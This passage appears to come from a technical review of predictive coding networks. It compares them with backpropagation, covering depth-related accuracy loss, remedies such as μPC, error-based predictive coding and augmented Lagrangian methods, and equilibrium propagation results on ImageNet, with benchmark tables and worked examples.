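Song and colleagues also used data from a human experiment in which 24 participants moved a stick against a sideways push. The push was in one direction when the background was blue and in the other when it was red. Later, a single trial combined red with the push that had gone with blue, which changed how participants responded to blue.

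A predictive coding network reproduced the effect because the push activated the hidden unit for the blue context, so that unit's connections could change. The unit stayed inactive under backpropagation, so its outgoing connections could not change. This supports the idea that activity settles before learning. However, other mechanisms could infer the missing context, and earlier researchers had explained the data with Bayesian models.

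In *Augmented Lagrangian Predictive Coding*, Seely and Gould (2026) tried to combine some of these benefits with backpropagation's gradients. They gave each hidden layer an extra variable that adds up its prediction errors during inference and pushes the activities back towards their original values. In linear networks, the weight updates converge exactly to backpropagation's without needing to freeze the predictions. However, the activities end where they started, so the network loses prospective configuration. Letting the extra variable leak gives an adjustable compromise between backpropagation's gradients and prospective configuration.

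### A later test of sample efficiency

Oliviers and colleagues explained why predictive coding should reduce interference in linear networks. Under backpropagation, each layer's contribution to the change in output is the output error multiplied by a matrix that depends on the weights above that layer. These matrices usually turn the error away from the target. Predictive coding first multiplies the error by the inverse of their sum, which is the matrix version of dividing by 1 + w₂² in the chain. The distortion cancels completely if the dot product of a layer's activities before and after inference is the same for every layer.

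The benefit therefore depends on how the weights start. Oliviers and colleagues compared PyTorch's default initialisation, under which activity shrinks rapidly with depth, with one designed to preserve its size. They measured target alignment after one update in linear networks with 512 units per layer, averaging over ten runs:

| Initial weights | Hidden layers | Predictive coding | Backpropagation |
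|---|---|---|---|
| Activity-preserving | 1 | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| Activity-preserving | 8 | 0.99 | 0.71 |
| Activity-preserving | 12 | 0.98 | 0.68 |
| PyTorch default | 1 | 0.97 | 0.90 |
| PyTorch default | 8 | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| PyTorch default | 12 | 0.16 | 0.46 |

With 12 hidden layers and the default weights, backpropagation had the higher average alignment, and predictive coding's results varied widely (standard deviation 0.52). An advantage in shallow networks therefore does not guarantee one in deep networks.

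The team also trained non-linear networks to reproduce images from CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and STL-10. Predictive coding had a lower reconstruction error in all 18 combinations of dataset, depth and width of the narrowest layer, with backpropagation's error 1.4 to 2.6 times as high. But training stopped after 250 or 300 weight updates, so these tests measure early progress. The networks also did not classify anything.

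Other methods can also have high target alignment. Natural-gradient methods, which rescale backpropagation's updates to account for how the weights interact, can achieve an alignment of 1. Oliviers and colleagues could also raise predictive coding's alignment to 1 in linear networks by rescaling its updates, but the version for batches is not local, and they consider the rescaling biologically implausible.

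Innocenti similarly interprets predictive coding as an approximate second-order method, which uses the curvature of the loss as well as its slope. This may explain why it progresses faster in some experiments. Even so, Innocenti writes in a 2025 thesis that its advantages over backpropagation are not consistently observed, and the later results of Oliviers and colleagues still depend on depth and initialisation.

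### How local the algorithm is

Locality alone does not clearly distinguish predictive coding from backpropagation. Rosenbaum points out that backpropagation can also use local weight updates if feedback connections carry the error terms to each layer. In predictive coding, the error also has to travel through every layer, but the network's own activity carries it.

Making predictive coding match backpropagation adds requirements that unmodified predictive coding doesn't have. With fixed predictions, each unit has to store its original activity while its current activity changes. With timed updates, each connection has to detect when an error first arrives.

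Both algorithms also normally use the forward weights to send errors back. Whittington and Bogacz defended this symmetry by assuming that the forward and feedback weights start equal. Song and colleagues add that symmetry could develop from unequal starting weights if all weights slowly decay. The initial differences would then fade, while learning would keep making the same changes to both sets of weights.

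Seely and Gould cite predictive coding variants from 2020 and 2021 that remove the need for weight transport and can also omit the slopes of the non-linear functions from the feedback. Avoiding weight transport might reduce accuracy. The evidence for this comes from feedback alignment, which did well on MNIST but fell far behind backpropagation on ImageNet unless the feedback weights learned to match the forward ones.

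This may not hold for predictive coding. Wrong feedback weights distort only the error signal in feedback alignment, but in predictive coding they also distort the hidden activities used to update the weights. The inference phase is also no longer guaranteed to lower the energy.

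## Why do deep predictive coding networks lose accuracy, and what restores it?

Predictive coding classifies images about as accurately as backpropagation in networks of around five layers. Adding more layers usually helps backpropagation but lowers the accuracy of predictive coding. A major cause is that the inference phase ends before enough of the output error has reached the early layers. Of four remedies from 2025 and 2026, two train networks of up to 128 layers on easy images. The other two handle harder images in networks of 10 to 18 layers but give up some locality.

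### Where the gap opens

Most early studies of predictive coding used their own small tasks and architectures, which made their results hard to compare. Pinchetti, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Predictive Coding Networks*, trained the same networks with several versions of predictive coding and with backpropagation. Three of the networks, with five, seven and nine layers, are of the VGG type, a plain stack of convolutional layers. The fourth, ResNet-18, has 18 layers and residual connections.

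The versions differ mainly in how they introduce the label. Standard predictive coding clamps the output at the target. Nudging moves the output only part of the way toward the target t, from its forward-pass value y to y + β(t − y), where β is between 0 and 1. Negative nudging moves the output away from the target and reverses the weight update. Centred nudging picks one of these two kinds of nudging at random for each pass through the data. The team also tested incremental predictive coding, which updates the weights during inference.

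The table gives top-1 accuracy in per cent, averaged over five runs. Each figure is the best average among either two loss functions or several versions.

| Dataset | Network | Standard predictive coding | Best version of predictive coding | Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | VGG-5 | 88.0 | 89.5 | 89.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG-7 | 84.6 | 88.4 | 89.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG-9 | 78.1 | 87.2 | 90.0 |
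| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 53.7 | 70.4 | 93.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | VGG-5 | 60.0 | 67.2 | 66.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | VGG-7 | 56.8 | 64.8 | 65.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | VGG-9 | 58.3 | 60.7 | 65.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-18 | 22.8 | 29.5 | 72.3 |
| Tiny ImageNet | VGG-5 | 41.3 | 46.4 | 44.9 |
| Tiny ImageNet | VGG-7 | 41.2 | 41.2 | 46.1 |
| Tiny ImageNet | VGG-9 | 39.6 | 41.6 | 45.7 |
| Tiny ImageNet | ResNet-18 | 14.2 | 16.0 | 58.0 |

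With five layers, the best version of predictive coding is slightly more accurate than backpropagation on all three datasets. With nine layers, it is 3 to 5 points behind, and with ResNet-18 it is 23 points behind on CIFAR-10 and more than 40 behind on the other two. The gap also appears in shallower networks when the images are harder. With seven layers, the gap is 1.5 points on CIFAR-10 but 5 on Tiny ImageNet.

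The comparison favors predictive coding in one way, because its best figure was chosen from six combinations of version and loss, and backpropagation's from only two. But Pinchetti and colleagues also limited the number of inference steps to keep training times comparable. ResNet-18 had at most 24 steps, so stopping inference too early could explain part of its poor result.

### Errors that stay near the output

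Goemaere, Oliviers and colleagues (2025), in *ePC*, worked out how much of the output error first reaches each layer during inference. The activity step size γ multiplies the signal once for every layer it crosses. If the output is layer L, the first change in layer k is therefore

Δhₖ ∝ γ^(L−k) · (output error)

apart from the effect of the weights. In a chain where every weight is 1 and the output error is 1, the first changes are:

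| Layers back from the output | First change with γ = 0.1 | First change with γ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| 4 | 0.0001 | 0.00000001 |
| 8 | 0.00000001 | 0.0000000000000001 |

Neural networks usually run in 32-bit arithmetic, which keeps about seven significant digits. Adding 0.00000001 to an activity of 1 leaves exactly 1, so the signal disappears after eight layers with γ = 0.1 and after four with γ = 0.01. The activity starts to change only when the error above it has grown large enough not to be rounded away, and the next layer then has the same delay.

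In theory, the error signal moves back one layer per inference step, but in a 20-layer linear network trained on MNIST, Goemaere and colleagues found that it took about 30 steps to cross nine layers and nearly 100 to cross the whole network. If inference stops sooner, the earliest layers never learn and keep their random starting weights. Checking whether the activities have stopped changing doesn't reveal the problem, because they are also constant before the signal reaches them.

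Pinchetti and colleagues measured the resulting imbalance in a network with only two hidden layers, trained on Fashion-MNIST. With γ = 0.01, the energy in the first hidden layer was about a millionth of that in the last layer. With γ = 1, the two energies were similar, but accuracy was much worse.

A large step size fails because the activities overshoot. In a long chain with weights of 1, they diverge if the step size γ is above about 0.5. Even just below that limit, the first signal halves at every layer and is lost to rounding after about 24 layers. When Pinchetti and colleagues used large activity steps and a simpler weight optimiser in ResNet-18, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was only 39.9% with standard predictive coding and 43.2% with the incremental version.

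When a chain with weights of 1 settles completely, it divides the output error equally among all its layers, as in the earlier example where each of two connections received half. In this simple case, the energy is uneven entirely because inference stops before the network has settled.

Giving the error a shorter route through the network can raise accuracy a great deal. Pinchetti and colleagues added one connection from an early layer of a 19-layer VGG network to its classification stage, and accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 25.3% to 74.0%. But the connection also lets the classifier use early features directly, so part of the gain may have come from the network working like a shallower one.

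### Slow settling and unstable activities

More inference steps would eventually deliver the error, but the number needed grows quickly with depth. *μPC* (Innocenti, Achour and Buckley, 2025) explains this through the curvature of the energy as the activities change. The step size must be small enough for the direction with the greatest curvature, which makes progress slow in the direction with the least. The ratio of the two curvatures is the condition number, and a problem with a high ratio is called ill-conditioned.

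For a chain with weights of 1, the condition number is 1 with one hidden unit, about 48 with ten and about 4,100 with a hundred. The number of steps needed grows roughly in proportion to the condition number. In randomly initialised networks, Innocenti and colleagues found that the condition number rises with width and especially with depth, and that residual connections make it far higher. The condition number also rises during training, and Adam, an optimiser that adapts its step sizes, did not seem to help.

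Researchers disagree about whether these problems come from predictive coding itself or from simulating it on digital computers. Goemaere and colleagues blame the simulation and expect a physical circuit to settle almost instantly at any depth. Innocenti and colleagues suggest that ill-conditioning does not depend on the hardware. Greater numerical precision would remove the rounding delay but would not change the curvature of the energy.

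Depth also affects the forward pass that sets the initial activities. With standard initial weights, activities shrink towards zero with depth in fully connected networks but grow in residual networks. Each layer of a linear residual network doubles the average squared activity, so 128 layers would multiply it by about 3 × 10³⁸.

Backpropagation has the same difficulty, which normalisation layers usually solve by rescaling the activities. Researchers have tended to leave these layers out of predictive coding networks. Innocenti and colleagues think this is because rescaling activities seems to conflict with letting them settle.

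### Scaling predictions with depth

Innocenti and colleagues stabilised the forward pass with a method called μPC, which multiplies each layer's prediction by a constant. For a hidden layer with a residual connection, the energy is

½‖hₖ − hₖ₋₁ − a · Wₖφ(hₖ₋₁)‖², where a = 1/√(NL)

Here N is the number of units per layer and L is the number of layers. The starting weights have a variance of 1. The input layer's constant is 1 divided by the square root of the number of inputs, and the output layer's constant is 1/N.

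In a linear network with L layers, each hidden layer now multiplies the average squared activity by 1 + 1/L instead of 2, so the total growth stays below a factor of about 2.7 at any depth. The constants come from an existing scheme for training deep networks with backpropagation.

The team trained fully connected residual networks of 8 to 128 layers, with as many inference steps as hidden layers. The 128-layer networks reached about 98% on MNIST after five passes through the data and about 89% on Fashion-MNIST in fewer than 15. The best learning rates for a small network also worked for larger ones, so the team could tune the rates for Fashion-MNIST on an eight-layer network and avoid a compute-intensive search at 128 layers.

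These experiments show that very deep predictive coding networks can be trained, but not that the extra depth is useful. Pinchetti and colleagues had already reached 98.5% on MNIST and 89.9% on Fashion-MNIST with only three hidden layers. Innocenti and colleagues did not test convolutional networks or harder images.

The method also leaves inference ill-conditioned. It may work because the forward pass starts the activities much closer to their settled values, as the team observed in linear networks. Inference still matters, since using a single inference step reduced accuracy, especially in deeper networks.

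μPC might succeed simply by turning predictive coding into backpropagation. Innocenti and colleagues proved that the two give the same gradients in linear residual networks when the width is much larger than the depth. At the start of training, this required a width of about 32 times the depth. Their deepest networks were only about four times as wide as they were deep, and in linear networks the match broke down during training, so this is unlikely to be the full explanation.

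μPC's scaling constants depend only on the network's dimensions and are fixed before training begins, so the updates remain as local as before. μPC lets predictive coding train deeper networks, but there is no evidence yet that it helps with harder tasks.

### Optimising errors in place of activities

Goemaere and colleagues instead changed which quantities the inference phase adjusts. Their method, error-based predictive coding (ePC), treats the errors as the free variables and computes each activity from them:

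hₖ = fₖ(Wₖ, hₖ₋₁) + εₖ

The energy is the same as before, but a change in any error now passes forward through all later layers and alters the output. Each inference step changes the errors by

Δεₖ = −γ · [εₖ + (∂y/∂εₖ)ᵀg]

where y is the output, g is the gradient of the output loss with respect to y, and ∂y/∂εₖ measures how a change in the layer's error affects the output. A backward pass through the whole network calculates the second term for every layer. The step size γ multiplies the result once, not once per layer, so the signal does not shrink with distance.

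Suppose a chain has eight hidden units, weights of 1, an output error of 1 and γ = 0.1. If the errors are the free variables, the first step raises all eight hidden errors to 0.1, already close to their settled value of 1/9, or about 0.111. If the activities are the free variables, the first hidden unit doesn't change until the eighth step, and then by only 0.00000001.

Goemaere and colleagues proved that both forms have the same settled states, and therefore the same weight updates once inference has finished. A non-linear network can have several settled states, so the two forms could in theory reach different ones, although they saw no sign of this. In the 20-layer linear network, the new form settled more than 100 times faster.

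Goemaere and colleagues repeated much of the benchmark. The table gives accuracy in per cent with a squared-error loss. The ResNet-18 figures for the standard method come from Pinchetti and colleagues, because Goemaere's team could not train that network stably with that method.

| Dataset | Network | Standard predictive coding | Error-based predictive coding | Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
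| CIFAR-10 | VGG-5 | 86.7 | 88.7 | 88.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG-7 | 77.8 | 89.0 | 88.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG-9 | 76.4 | 88.8 | 90.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 53.7 | 92.2 | 92.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | VGG-5 | 50.4 | 64.4 | 64.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | VGG-7 | 42.9 | 66.6 | 66.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | VGG-9 | 45.7 | 61.4 | 66.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-18 | 22.8 | 68.5 | 69.9 |

Most of the gap disappears, including in ResNet-18, where it had been largest. But VGG-9 is still 5 points behind on CIFAR-100, and VGG-7 is 6.5 points behind with a cross-entropy loss. On Fashion-MNIST, in a four-layer network with little signal decay, the standard method was slightly better, at 88.0% against 87.0%.

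This is strong evidence that signal decay causes much of the loss of accuracy, because the energy and the weight-update formula stay the same. It is weaker evidence for predictive coding as an alternative to backpropagation. The first inference step gives each layer γ times the error term that backpropagation computes, and Goemaere and colleagues report that their best settings consistently approximated backpropagation. The accuracies therefore provide little evidence about fully settled networks, where the two methods differ most.

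Error-based predictive coding works with deeper networks and harder images, at least up to ResNet-18 and CIFAR-100, but only its weight update is local. Each inference step requires a backward pass through the whole network, which predictive coding was meant to avoid. Goemaere and colleagues accept this because they intend the method for fast simulation of circuits that would run standard predictive coding.

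### A timed boost and stored predictions

Qi, Forasassi and colleagues (2025), in *Towards the Training of Deeper Predictive Coding Neural Networks*, kept activities as the free variables and changed how strongly each error counts during inference. They did this through the precision, the inverse of each error's variance. Instead of fixing every variance at 1, they set the variance of layer k at inference step t to

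Σₖ(t) = γ if k = L − t, and 1 otherwise

This method is called spiking precision, although it is unrelated to spiking networks. The error first reaches layer k at step t = L − k. Dividing by γ at that step cancels the step size, so the first signal passes on at full strength. All other steps keep the small step size that stability requires.

Their alternative, decaying precision, also gives a layer its greatest precision when the error arrives, then reduces it exponentially. The precision s steps after arrival is proportional to e^(−cs), where c sets the speed of the decay, and each layer's precisions add up to 1 over the inference phase.

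The team suspected a further problem. By the end of inference, activities near the output may be far from their forward-pass values, but the network uses forward-pass values when it classifies a new image. Their forward update therefore replaces the usual error in the weight update with

ε̃ₖ = hₖ(T) − μₖ(0)

where hₖ(T) is the activity after the last inference step and μₖ(0) is the original forward-pass prediction. In the earlier chain with an input of 1, weights of 1 and a target of 2, the settled output error is 0.5. The forward update uses 2 − 1 = 1, the same output error as backpropagation.

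Qi and colleagues also adapted batch normalisation, which rescales activities using their mean and variance across a batch of images. During inference the network processes the same batch many times, which may distort the running averages it later uses for testing. They updated the averages only in the learning phase.

The table gives top-1 accuracy in per cent. The predictive coding networks use the adapted normalisation, and the backpropagation networks use the ordinary kind.

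| Method | CIFAR-10, 10 layers | CIFAR-100, 10 layers | Tiny ImageNet, 15 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard predictive coding | 76.2 | 50.8 | 22.9 |
| Spiking precision only | 83.2 | 56.2 | 18.0 |
| Forward update only | 79.4 | 60.3 | 28.6 |
| Decaying precision and forward update | 91.5 | 69.8 | 30.8 |
| Spiking precision and forward update | 93.3 | 72.0 | 53.0 |
| Backpropagation | 92.7 | 71.3 | 53.2 |

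Only spiking precision combined with the forward update matched backpropagation on Tiny ImageNet in a network with 15 hidden layers. Without normalisation of either kind, this combination reached 42.5% and backpropagation 44.5%, so the close match does not depend on normalisation. These figures are somewhat optimistic for every method because each is the best test accuracy reached during training.

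Uneven energy may not be the whole explanation, because the new methods reduced the imbalance only slightly, even where they restored most of the accuracy. The successful combination may work because it approximates backpropagation. Its setup resembles the conditions under which predictive coding exactly matches backpropagation, where the effective step size is 1 when an error first arrives and the predictions keep their forward-pass values.

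Qi and colleagues' method therefore works with more layers than the successful networks in the benchmark, on images as hard as any the benchmark includes. Its updates still use signals available at each connection, but they require more memory and coordination. Each unit must store its original prediction, which the team admits makes the method less biologically plausible. Each layer must also raise its precision at exactly the right step, and batch normalisation combines information from different images.

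### Accumulating errors during inference

Augmented Lagrangian Predictive Coding (PC-ALM), the May 2026 method of Seely and Gould, accumulates each hidden layer's errors in an extra variable λₖ, which starts at zero:

λₖ ← λₖ + α · εₖ

where α sets how fast the errors accumulate. The sum λₖ + εₖ then replaces εₖ in the updates of the hidden activities and their incoming weights. In the chain with a target of 2, the hidden activity first rises above 1. Its error makes λ grow, which pushes the activity back to 1. By then the error is zero and λ is 1, so the first weight changes by η, exactly as in backpropagation.

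The extra variable also carries error information through the network faster. In standard predictive coding, it spreads by diffusion, so travelling twice as far takes about four times as many steps. Seely and Gould calculated that with the extra variable, error information travels as a wave, at about √(αγ) layers per step. With α = 1 and γ = 0.25, the speed is about half a layer per step, so the wave crosses a 64-layer network in about 128 steps.

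Seely and Gould tested this on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, using fully connected residual networks with widths and depths from 8 to 128. With twice as many inference steps as layers, PC-ALM matched backpropagation throughout that range. Standard predictive coding was less accurate in deep, narrow networks, even with depth-dependent scaling similar to that of Innocenti and colleagues. In a network with 64 layers of 32 units, accuracy after one training pass through Fashion-MNIST was 61.7% with standard predictive coding, 75.2% with PC-ALM and 76.2% with backpropagation.

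The advantage was much smaller on harder images. In ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, PC-ALM raised accuracy from 55.9% to 74.2%, but backpropagation reached 90.4%. On Tiny ImageNet, PC-ALM raised accuracy from 12.0% to 19.7%, and backpropagation reached 44.9%. These runs used 96 inference steps, four times the benchmark's maximum, so a shortage of steps is a less convincing explanation here.

PC-ALM also depends on a good starting point. Adding random noise to the initial activities lowered accuracy. When the noise was as large as the activities, PC-ALM did worse than standard predictive coding, although both had accuracy below 40%.

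Every update is local, since the extra variable needs only its own layer's error, but the network must reset that variable for each new image. The method can therefore train very deep networks with local updates, though it only partly succeeds on difficult images.

### Depth, difficulty and locality

The table lists two results for each of the four remedies. The first is the deepest network trained with it that reached about the accuracy of backpropagation or a shallow network. The second is the hardest images on which it came within 2 points of backpropagation or the benchmark's best result.

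| Remedy | Greatest depth | Hardest images | Added non-local requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Innocenti and colleagues | 128 layers | Fashion-MNIST | None |
| Goemaere and colleagues | 18 layers | CIFAR-100 | A backward pass at every inference step |
| Qi and colleagues | 15 hidden layers | Tiny ImageNet | Stored predictions, timed precision and batch statistics |
| Seely and Gould | 128 layers | Fashion-MNIST | None |

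All four still need matching forward and feedback weights, so they have the same weight transport problem as ordinary predictive coding.

The two fully local remedies succeed only on images that a shallow network already classifies well. This may be partly because the experiments differ. Innocenti and colleagues tested only fully connected networks, and nobody has yet reported combining their scaling with Qi and colleagues' schedule and weight update.

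The backpropagation baselines vary too. On Tiny ImageNet, backpropagation reached 58.0% with ResNet-18 in the benchmark, 53.2% with Qi and colleagues' 15-layer network and 44.9% with Seely and Gould's ResNet-18, which used a different form of normalisation. A method can therefore match backpropagation in one network and still fall short of the best accuracy backpropagation can reach on those images.

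In a thesis completed in October 2025, Innocenti concluded that predictive coding would need more expressive architectures and hardware designed for it to compete with backpropagation at scale. In *Training a Predictive Coding Network on ImageNet using Equilibrium Propagation*, Kerjan, Høier and Scellier (2026) trained a ten-layer predictive coding network on full-size ImageNet using ordinary graphics processors, so training on a large dataset does not require new hardware.

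## Has predictive coding matched backpropagation on ImageNet?

Predictive coding has nearly matched backpropagation on ImageNet in one ten-layer network. In June 2026, Kerjan and colleagues trained a convolutional predictive coding network on full-size ImageNet to a top-5 error of 13.23%, against 12.20% for the same network trained with backpropagation. They used equilibrium propagation, which estimates backpropagation's gradient from how a settled network responds to a small push at its output. The hardest dataset in the earlier depth studies was the much smaller Tiny ImageNet.

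### Equilibrium propagation

In *Equilibrium Propagation* (2016), Scellier and Bengio introduced a method for training Hopfield networks, whose units influence one another in both directions until their activities settle. The networks settle both to produce an answer and to learn from a mistake, whereas backpropagation needs a special kind of computation to send errors back. Networks with up to three hidden layers learned to classify every MNIST training image correctly. The method also applies to other systems that settle by lowering an energy function, including predictive coding networks.

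Training adds a small term to the energy:

F = E + βC

Here E is the usual energy, the cost C measures how wrong the output is, and β sets how strongly the cost nudges the output. When β = 0, the network settles at its forward-pass activities, where every prediction error is zero. A small positive β moves the output slightly towards a lower cost, and the resulting errors spread back through the hidden layers.

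The gradient follows from a property of settled states. Once the network has settled, a slight change in any activity leaves F the same to first order. The settled value of F, written F*, therefore depends on β and on a weight w only through the terms in which they appear directly:

∂F*/∂β = C and ∂F*/∂w = ∂E/∂w

Differentiating the first expression by w must give the same result as differentiating the second by β. At β = 0, this means

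dC/dw = d/dβ (∂E/∂w)

The left side is the gradient that backpropagation computes. To estimate the right side, the network settles under a small nudge, and each connection compares its own ∂E/∂w with the value it had before the nudge.

In a predictive coding network, the value before the nudge is zero because all the errors are zero, so one settled state is enough. The weight update is then the ordinary predictive coding update (the receiving unit's error times the sending unit's output) divided by β.

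### One-sided, random-sign and centred estimates

The scalar chain has an input of 1, weights of 1 and a target of 2, and the cost is half the squared difference between the output and the target. Both errors settle at β/(1 + 2β), and the hidden activity settles at 1 + β/(1 + 2β). With β = 0.1, the errors are 0.083 and the hidden activity is 1.083. Dividing by β gives updates of 0.83η for the first weight and 0.90η for the second.

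A negative β pushes the output away from the target. The centred estimate averages the results of the two nudges, whose errors partly cancel:

| Estimate | Change in first weight ÷ η | Change in second weight ÷ η |
|---|---|---|
| One-sided, towards the target (β = 0.1) | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| One-sided, away from the target (β = −0.1) | 1.25 | 1.09 |
| Centred | 1.04 | 1.00 |
| Backpropagation | 1.00 | 1.00 |

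The random-sign estimate uses one of the two nudges, chosen at random for each image, so the network has to settle once per image instead of twice. Its average equals the centred estimate, but individual updates are less accurate.

Reducing the nudge size, β, improves the centred estimate faster than the one-sided estimate, because the centred error shrinks in proportion to β² and the one-sided error in proportion to β. Reducing β to 0.01 lowers the error for the first weight from 0.17 to 0.02 with the one-sided estimate, which nudges towards the target, and from 0.04 to 0.0004 with the centred estimate. But if β is too small, rounding erases the changes before they reach the early layers.

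The centred estimate still has some error because the pull on the output weakens as the output approaches the target and strengthens as it moves away. *PotentialEP* (Gower, 2026) removes this asymmetry by keeping the pull at its initial strength. In the chain, the centred estimates for both weights are then exactly 1, even with β = 0.1.

### Nudging and clamping

Clamping fixes the output, whereas nudging lets it keep changing in response to the rest of the network. The output can also be fixed at a value only partway to the target. Pinchetti and colleagues called this nudging in their benchmark, but Kerjan and colleagues classify it as clamping because the output cannot change once it is set.

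The difference affects the gradient estimate. Clamping the chain's output a tenth of the way to the target has the same effect as setting the target to 1.1 in the earlier comparison with backpropagation. Even when divided by 0.1, the updates are only about half as large as backpropagation's. With several outputs, they can also point in a different direction, however small the step.

Nudging also works with any differentiable cost function, while clamping doesn't let researchers choose one. This mattered when Kerjan and colleagues compared the two in VGG5, a small convolutional network. The two approaches did about equally well on CIFAR-100. On ImageNet shrunk to 32 × 32 pixels, nudging with a cross-entropy cost, which penalises a low probability for the correct class, was clearly better than clamping. Nudging only towards the target did not have this advantage.

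Most of the benefit probably came from the cost function, since nudging with squared error also did clearly worse than nudging with cross-entropy. Backpropagation benefited about as much from the change. Switching from squared error to cross-entropy reduced top-1 error on the small ImageNet images from 70.7% to 59.8% for backpropagation and from 70.8% to 60.0% for centred equilibrium propagation.

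On these images, the random-sign estimate and nudging only away from the target both did about as well as the centred estimate. Nudging only towards the target did poorly, probably because each one-sided method minimises a slightly different quantity from the true cost. In the chain, the true cost is 0.5, but the quantity minimised is 0.42 when nudging towards the target and 0.63 when nudging away. Lowering a quantity that is always at least as large as the cost eventually forces the cost down, whereas a quantity below the cost can fall without the cost falling. A larger gradient error alone can't explain the poor result, since in the chain nudging away has the larger error.

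### How the network settles

During inference, the error had to pass through ten layers. Kerjan and colleagues used an activity step size of 1, which avoids the usual signal decay. Updating all the layers at once worked poorly with large steps, so they updated the even-numbered layers and then the odd-numbered ones, which moves the error back two layers per iteration. The ImageNet network used ten iterations and a β of 0.05.

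They also changed how the network's rectified linear units respond to feedback. In the usual update, even weak positive feedback can switch on a unit that the layer below strongly inhibits. The modified update adds the feedback to the unit's original negative input, so the unit stays off unless the feedback is strong enough to overcome the inhibition. On CIFAR-10 with five iterations, training diverged with the usual update and ended with an error of 23.0%, compared with 7.8% for the modified one. With ten iterations, the usual update worked as well as the modified one.

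VGG5's final error on CIFAR-100 hardly depended on the settings as long as inference ran for at least four iterations and β was between 0.0002 and 0.1. This matters because each full-size ImageNet run took days.

In the ten-layer network, settling often increased the total energy F, so F did not end at its lowest possible value. Equilibrium propagation does not require the lowest value, since its derivation holds at any state where the activities have stopped changing.

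### The full-size ImageNet result

Kerjan and colleagues first tested the centred method on four smaller datasets, with three runs per setting. Its average top-1 error was within half a percentage point of backpropagation's on all four, with either cost function. They then trained VGG10, which has eight convolutional and two fully connected layers, on full-size ImageNet for 50 passes through the data:

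| Training method | Top-1 error | Top-5 error | Training time on one A100 GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | 32.35% | 12.20% | 36 hours |
| Equilibrium propagation, centred | 33.81% | 13.23% | 18 days |
| Equilibrium propagation, random-sign | 34.73% | 14.02% | 10 days |

The centred method's top-1 error is 1.5 percentage points higher than backpropagation's, and its top-5 error is 1.0 point higher. The team doesn't report the number of runs or the spread of these figures, so the gap's exact size is uncertain. But the gap is probably real, because it reappeared in a second version of the network with two added skip connections, which carry activity past several layers. In that version, top-1 error was 33.92% with the centred method and 32.40% with backpropagation.

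The comparison is fairly well controlled. Both methods trained the same architecture, and the team chose shared settings, such as the learning rate, before tuning those specific to equilibrium propagation. Both networks need only a forward pass at test time, so the difference in accuracy comes from their learned weights.

Kerjan and colleagues describe this as the first demonstration of predictive coding networks at ImageNet scale. Whether it is the first depends on what counts as a demonstration, since Cardoni and Leroux mention earlier recurrent versions with promising but less competitive results on ImageNet. Al Mubasher and Awad's August 2026 survey omits the June result and lists no full ImageNet result for predictive coding.

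### A close match to a modest baseline

The backpropagation baseline is far less accurate than current ImageNet models. Its top-5 error of 12.20% is lower than the 15.3% of AlexNet, the network that made deep learning prominent in 2012. But its top-1 accuracy of 67.65% is slightly lower than the 69.25% that *From the Drosophila Visual Connectome to General-Purpose Computer Vision* (2026) reports for ResNet-18, a small network.

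Modern designs do much better. *LiAuto-MindViT* (2026) describes two compact image networks that reach 81.3% and 83.9% accuracy. Codesota's public leaderboard, *ImageNet-1k, still the deciding test* (2026), lists a best accuracy of 91.0% in May 2026, from a model first trained on other data. Al Mubasher and Awad report that even a spiking transformer has reached 85.65%, although it was trained with surrogate gradients.

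VGG10's ten layers are few by current standards, and many modern networks also contain normalisation layers. Matching backpropagation in VGG10 therefore doesn't show that predictive coding could train these stronger networks. Kerjan and colleagues expect deep residual networks with batch normalisation to be more accurate but to need much longer inference phases, though they have not tested this.

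The experiment shows that settling can estimate the gradient accurately enough to train a convolutional network on more than a million photographs. It does not show that predictive coding's own updates are better than backpropagation's. The two methods compute the same gradient as β approaches zero, and the team relied on this when choosing settings. A small nudge barely moves the hidden activities, so the network loses most of the prospective configuration that Song and colleagues credit with reducing interference.

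The weight updates are local, but other parts of the procedure are not, and the weight transport problem remains. With random-sign nudging, every connection must also receive the sign of the current nudge, because a negative β reverses the update. A single broadcast signal could supply that sign. In the centred method, each connection must compare two settled states, which is harder to reconcile with biology, and the network must return to its starting activities between them.

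All these experiments simulated the settling on a GPU. Kerjan and colleagues say it is unclear whether a physical device could carry out their inference phase efficiently.

### Results since June 2026

No later predictive coding result on full-size ImageNet has appeared, but researchers have extended the approach in other ways. In October, Gower used equilibrium propagation to train a predictive coding network that generates CIFAR-10 images instead of classifying them. Its updates pointed in almost exactly the same direction as backpropagation's, with a cosine similarity of 0.9998. Its images scored 3.64 on the Fréchet inception distance, which compares the statistics of generated and real images (lower is better), while backpropagation scored 3.54. As in the ImageNet experiment, the method succeeded by closely following backpropagation's gradient.

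In *Circular Predictive Coding Unlocks Effective Depth*, Salvatori and Forasassi (2026) joined the ends of a short predictive coding network to form a loop. Activity passes around the loop until it settles, so the amount of processing depends on how many times it goes around instead of the number of layers. On ImageNet at 32 × 32 pixels, a two-layer loop with a three-layer input stage reached 39.3% top-1 accuracy. The same network reached 39.2% when trained with the exact gradient of its settled state, the standard method for such loops.

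The loop did better than the ordinary predictive coding networks in that study, the best of which reached 36.2% accuracy. It did not beat the VGG5 of Kerjan and colleagues, which had 40.0% accuracy on the same dataset (reported as 60.0% error). The loop did beat the VGG5 on CIFAR-10 (93.5% to 92.2%) and CIFAR-100 (72.4% to 69.9%).

Salvatori and Forasassi also trained a transformer with 8.7 million parameters, a single block that feeds back into itself, to predict the next word or word fragment in a text. The usual measure, perplexity, is lower when the model gives the correct continuation a higher probability. On WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, perplexity was 110.8 with equilibrium propagation and 112.6 with the exact gradient. On simple children's stories, the scores were 13.0 and 13.3, a difference within the variation between runs.

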